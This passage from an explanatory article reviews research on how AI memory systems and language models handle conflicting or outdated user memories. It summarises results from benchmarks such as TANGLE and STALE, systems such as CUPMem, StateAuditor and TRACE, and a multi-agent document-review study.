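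In 193 cases, the best choice depends on context that the request leaves out. In one, Greg, a seasonal firefighter, usually avoids alcohol on weeknights and drinks moderately at weekends. But he drank on a Wednesday before a day off and turned down drinks on a Friday before an early equipment check, because his real rule is not to drink if he has to work the next day. He asks how to handle drinking during the fire season and the off-season, but doesn't mention what he is doing tomorrow.

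In another 121 cases, the person's behaviour keeps changing. Ethan, a retired accountant, has tried three times to log every expense. He gave up after about three weeks, then two weeks, then ten days, and between attempts he only glanced at his bank balance once a week. Now he wants the smartest way to track his budget. An assistant that followed his latest setup would recommend detailed logging again, although he has abandoned it sooner each time.

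Sources disagree in the remaining 227 cases, which are the closest to Ana's. In one, Elena needs medication instructions for her daughter that work at home and at daycare. A clinic record rules out ibuprofen, and the daycare's form mentions an earlier bad reaction to it. Elena reports the paediatrician told her to alternate ibuprofen with acetaminophen (paracetamol), and she suspects the clinic mixed in another child's record. A pharmacy's records show she has often bought ibuprofen, but not that a doctor approved it.

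Only the third kind of case is clearly a contradiction. Greg's memories only appear to conflict, since they are all true once their context is recorded, and Ethan's describe different months. In those cases, the hard part is deciding what to recommend now.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, graded each response from 0 to 4 on five abilities, for a maximum score of 20: recognising the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. Two people who graded a sample by the same criteria agreed exactly 59% of the time and to within one point 86% of the time, so small differences in score mean little.

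### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Even when given every relevant memory, the best model averaged less than 15 out of 20. The table gives the average for all five.

| What the conflict involves | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A missing context | 14.79 | 14.96 |
| Disagreeing sources | 11.92 | 11.58 |
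| Changing behaviour | 10.81 | 10.14 |

The models were better at recognising conflicts than at adjusting their confidence, and all five did worst at asking for the missing information. The gap was widest when behaviour kept changing. In those cases the models averaged about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, but only 0.65 to 1.03 for adjusting confidence and less than 0.7 for asking questions. Confidence and questions account for roughly two-thirds of the points they lost. A model might recount Ethan's three failed attempts accurately and then recommend a fourth without suggesting that it could fail too.

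Some of the lost points seem to come from the grading. Greg could get complete advice, such as "Check your roster, and don't drink if you have to work the next day," without answering any questions. A response that explains this well but asks nothing gets no marks for seeking information, so it can score at most 16. Greg might well prefer it to a response that asks about tomorrow.

For Elena, the missing question matters more, because nobody should give her daughter ibuprofen until the paediatrician has confirmed that it is safe. In the meantime, a good response could still suggest acetaminophen, which the clinic's record, the daycare's form and Elena's own account all allow. Database researchers would call this a consistent answer because it holds whichever source is right about ibuprofen. Keeping both sides of the dispute lets a model work this out.

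### What memory systems leave out

In a second version of the test, Yang and colleagues turned the memories into conversations instead of giving them to the models directly. The 2,580 conversations were spread over 10 to 18 months of each person's life. Four memory systems extracted what was worth keeping, and the researchers checked whether the memories each system returned still contained the whole conflict.

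| Memory system | Cases with the whole conflict preserved |
|---|---|
| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-Mem | 47.0% |
| MemOS | 46.2% |

When the whole conflict reached the models, they recognised and explained it about equally well with any of the four systems. They did worse when only part of it reached them, even though the graders assessed them only on that part. For example, if a system returns Elena's account without the clinic's record, a model can give sensible-sounding advice about ibuprofen, with nothing in the returned records to cast doubt on it.

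The figure for Mem0 is hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues give no version number. They cite Mem0's 2025 paper, but their study appeared in August 2026, four months after Mem0 stopped overwriting memories. Overwriting may have caused many of the losses if they tested the older design, but if they tested the newer one, the losses must have come from information it failed to extract or retrieve.

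Retrieving more memories also makes the models' responses worse. Yang and colleagues varied the number of distractors from none to six on 60 of the cases. The average score fell from 13.26 to 12.63 when scored by GPT-5.4, and from 13.35 to 12.48 when scored by Claude Opus 4.7. The models still recognised the conflicts nearly as often, but explained them less well and asked fewer useful questions. The drop is small, but a real search might return far more than six distractors.

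### Fixed rules and a choice of actions

A builder could try to avoid these problems by having a program settle every conflict with a fixed rule. Yang and colleagues tried three: taking the newest memory when behaviour keeps changing, taking the majority when the context is missing, and following a fixed ranking when sources disagree. Each rule always commits to one answer, so it was bound to score badly on a test that rewards calibrated confidence and useful questions.

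The majority rule often had at most a narrow majority to follow. The two sides were tied in 28% of the cases it covered and within one memory of each other in 71.5%, ties included. Even when there is a clear majority, it can mislead. In one case, two bank employees tell a shop owner that she has a business account, while a printed summary from her accountant classes it as personal. The two spoken assurances do not outweigh the document just because there are more of them, and the obvious next step is to ask the bank for written confirmation.

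A program that always asks for more information avoids rash advice but gives no help, and one that always lists the alternatives leaves the decision to the user. Another program gave cautious answers only when it found opposing words in the memories, but it detected just 18.1% of the conflicts. A store that flags conflicts by their wording would miss most cases like Greg's, because "drank on Wednesday" and "declined drinks on Friday" contain no obvious opposites.

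Yang and colleagues propose a conflict-aware action policy as an alternative. The model first identifies what is unresolved and chooses one of six actions: commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask the user, recommend verification, wait, or suggest a trial that is easy to reverse. It then writes a response that carries out that action. The model is instructed to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm.

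Claude Sonnet 5 adapted its choices to the kind of conflict without being told which kind it was. It suggested a trial in 68% of cases about changing behaviour, gave conditional advice in 52% of cases where context was missing, and recommended verification in 74% of cases where sources disagreed. Its confidence and GPT-4o's both matched the evidence better than when the models answered directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also became better calibrated but covered less of the relevant information, so its overall score barely changed. It still committed to an answer in 40% of the cases where sources disagreed.

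The two steps therefore help, but the comparison somewhat overstates how much. The six actions closely match what the graders reward, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model what a good answer looks like. The policy also takes two model calls per question. A clinic could use it only for questions that involve a recorded dispute, if its store marks disputes.

### When a later remark makes an old memory wrong

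TANGLE penalizes a model for settling a conflict that the evidence leaves open. STALE, a benchmark from May 2026, covers the opposite mistake. In each of its 400 scenarios, the user later says something that makes an earlier memory out of date without explicitly denying it, and a careful reader can tell which information is current.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, give the example of a user whose stored home is Seattle and who later mentions "setting up utilities in my new Austin apartment". The model has to find this remark in a history of 50 sessions, or about 150,000 tokens. It then faces three kinds of question:

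- A direct question about the old memory, such as whether the user still lives in Seattle.
- A question that takes the old memory for granted, such as which Seattle gym is nearest to the user's home.
- An open request whose answer depends on the current facts, such as a request for weekend ideas.

Half the scenarios change the stored fact itself, as here. In the other half, the change affects a different fact that depends on it. For example, moving to Austin also makes a stored commute out of date, even if the user never mentions the commute again.

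Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models in the benchmark's first results, at 55.2%. The results table in the benchmark's code repository, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*, also lists Claude Opus 4.6. The figures below are averages of the benchmark's two halves.

| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
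| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.8% | 9.5% | 39.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| Mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a fact as outdated when asked about it directly, but usually answered as if the fact were still true when the question assumed it. This is worrying for a clinic, because people often build assumptions into their questions. If a doctor asks what dose of amoxicillin to give Ana "since she isn't allergic", a model with the same weakness may calculate a dose without mentioning the form, even if both records are in its context.

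Adding a memory system did not solve the problem either. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly lower with Mem0 than without it. Another memory system, LightMem, often retrieved the newer remark and still gave outdated advice. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LightMem failed 78.6% of the open requests for which it had found the update.

### Revising memories before anyone asks

STALE introduces CUPMem (the last row of the table), a prototype that settles such conflicts at write time. When a new session arrives, a language model looks for stored memories that the session might affect, including memories about other subjects. It then keeps each one, marks it as outdated, replaces it, or marks the current value as unknown. The last option is for cases where the old value is no longer safe to use but nobody has supplied a new one.

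An outdated memory stays in the store as history, but the model that answers questions is not allowed to treat it as current. The design therefore keeps both a consistent current view and a record of what that view replaced. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. Most of the improvement came on the first two kinds of question. CUPMem reached only 37.5% on open requests, so settling the current value did not ensure that the model used it when planning.

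Sun and He suggest that programs that check a model's answer can miss outdated assumptions because they usually list the claims in the answer and compare each one with the evidence. A list of weekend ideas can depend on the user living in Seattle without naming the city, so the checker has no claim to compare. In their tests, such checkers caught 44% to 100% of outdated assumptions when the question or answer stated them, but only 6% to 38% on open requests.

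Their program, StateAuditor, therefore also lists the facts about the user that have changed and checks the draft answer against the current value of each. Before the program accepts a change, ordinary code checks that the quoted evidence exists and that the new statement is later than the old one. A model rewrites the draft if it depends on an outdated value.

StateAuditor scored 73.6% on all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version. A control with the same evidence and the same number of model calls scored 69.2%, so most of the gain came from checking the changes rather than from extra computation. A variant that was given all three questions about a scenario together scored 87.9%. Sun and He report that figure only as an upper bound, because the three questions together reveal information that an agent answering one of them would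 not have.

Even the standard version needs at least six extra model calls for each question. CUPMem does most of its checking when it stores a session, so later questions can reuse the results. Xiong and colleagues compared how much computation the two approaches need using TRACE, their own system, which checks an agent's old memories when the agent rejoins a team after an absence. A scan finds later events that might undermine a memory, and a second check determines whether they do. TRACE then shows the agent only the memories that pass, although the rejected ones can stay in an archive.

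On a subset of the indirect STALE scenarios, with an open-weight Qwen model, the results were:

| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No special checking | 33.3% | about 217,000 |
| TRACE, when the agent returns | 58.9% | 499,659 |
| CUPMem, when each memory arrives | 80.6% | 1,994,815 |

CUPMem, which checks every new session against the store, was the most accurate method but used about four times as many tokens as TRACE. However, each scenario had only three questions, and a store that people consult often would spread those tokens over many more answers.

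The choice of model matters at least as much as the method. Without special checking, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% on the full set of indirect scenarios and DeepSeek-V4 Flash scored 22.1%. With TRACE, they scored 88.8% and 54.4%. These figures can't be compared with the scores from May, because Xiong and colleagues rebuilt each scenario around an agent that leaves a team and returns. But they show that a capable model can handle many changes that nobody states outright.

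Checking is not always worthwhile. On Memora, a benchmark in which new information explicitly replaces old information, TRACE did no better than simpler memory systems. If a clinic's form has a field for the patient's current address, it is enough to overwrite the current value and keep the history. A language model's judgment is useful mainly when the change is implied, as when a patient mentions a new apartment without saying that their address has changed.

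Xiong and colleagues also compared two simple policies for a returning agent on a third set of cases, in which its old memory was only sometimes still valid. Restoring everything kept all the valid memories but rejected none of the outdated ones, and starting from nothing did the reverse. To keep the valid memories and reject the outdated ones, an agent has to judge each memory separately. TRACE kept between 92.6% and 98.3% of the valid information and rejected at least 98.4% of the outdated information, depending on the model.

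### The old fact beside the new one

Language models can still fail when told exactly how to settle a conflict. Poikarayil and colleagues, who ran the statement-swapping experiment described earlier, also varied how much text the model received. They asked Qwen2.5-7B 100 questions about a list of 455 numbered statements and told it that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. They used a keyword search to choose which statements it saw.

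| Statements retrieved (average) | All 100 questions | 74 questions with an outdated version | 26 questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 34 | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

The search found the newest statement for every question, so the model had the right fact even when it answered incorrectly. The search had also found any outdated statement from the start, so the 30 additional statements made an existing conflict harder to resolve. The pattern was the same with a longer list of 2,310 statements, where accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

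Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and the larger one in the swapping experiment did much better. Even so, the result suggests a trade-off for memory systems that keep every claim, as Mem0 now does. Retrieving more claims makes the model more likely to receive both sides of a conflict, but also gives it more text that could distract it. A short entry that lists both claims with their dates and sources would avoid this trade-off.

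Numbering the statements also lets a program apply the rule itself, as in StateFuse's tests. Abstaining in those tests lost far more than it saved. A language model's judgment adds little when the rule is that simple. TANGLE's cases have no such rule, and in STALE a model first has to recognise that two memories conflict.

### Two figures in different hands

An agent's instructions may not mention conflicts. In the document reviews that Zhang and colleagues studied, the agents had to write a report on anything worrying in a company's files, and nobody told them that the files contained 73 planted contradictions. The earlier account of that study compared a single agent with teams whose lead had to delegate all the reading, but the full experiment also included teams whose lead could delegate or read the documents itself.

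Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) each did all 11 reviews twice under each arrangement, with roughly equal spending. There were 438 chances to flag a contradiction under each arrangement.

| | Single agent | Delegation optional | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the lead or single agent | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
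| The final report contained both | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Even without delegation, agents usually failed to flag a conflict after reading both figures. Single agents read both figures in 220 cases and flagged the conflict in only 71, about a third. The rate varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Luna read both figures for 102 conflicts and flagged 23, while Claude Haiku 5.5 read both for only 31 and also flagged 23.

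Requiring delegation caused two further losses. The first occurred when workers summarised their documents for the lead. If one worker had read both figures, its report omitted at least one of them 50.5% of the time, and if the figures were in different workers' documents, at least one was lost 73.2% of the time.

The second loss came when the lead combined the reports. Both figures reached the lead in 107 cases. It flagged 52 of the 72 conflicts in which both figures came from the same worker, but only 6 of the 35 in which they came from different workers. A single agent working on the same 35 conflicts flagged 10. One likely explanation is that a worker with both figures had often noticed the discrepancy already, so the lead only had to repeat the warning. When the figures came in separate reports, the lead had to compare them itself.

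These groups depend on what the workers happened to read and report, so the experiment does not prove that splitting the evidence caused the whole difference. The required arrangement also forced the lead to delegate, divided the documents among workers and stopped the lead from reading them, all at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cleaner test that supplies the same evidence each time and varies only which agents receive it. Their conflicts were all numerical, and three of the grades they checked by hand were given for the wrong comparison.

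Optional delegation did best for all three models, but the lead's freedom to choose does not fully explain the result. The two GPT models used workers in fewer than half their reviews, and across all of those reviews each model's workers reported both figures for only one of 146 conflicts. Most of the evidence came from the lead's own reading. Claude Haiku 5.5 always used workers and improved the most, from 15.8% with a single agent to 30.1%. But its lead could also read the documents, and different workers could cover the same ones.

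For a clinic, this is a reason to divide records among agents by patient rather than by source. If one agent read only intake forms and another only hospital records, each could summarise its part of Ana's file accurately and miss the disagreement between them. An agent that sees every record about Ana's allergies can write down the disagreement before anyone summarises it.
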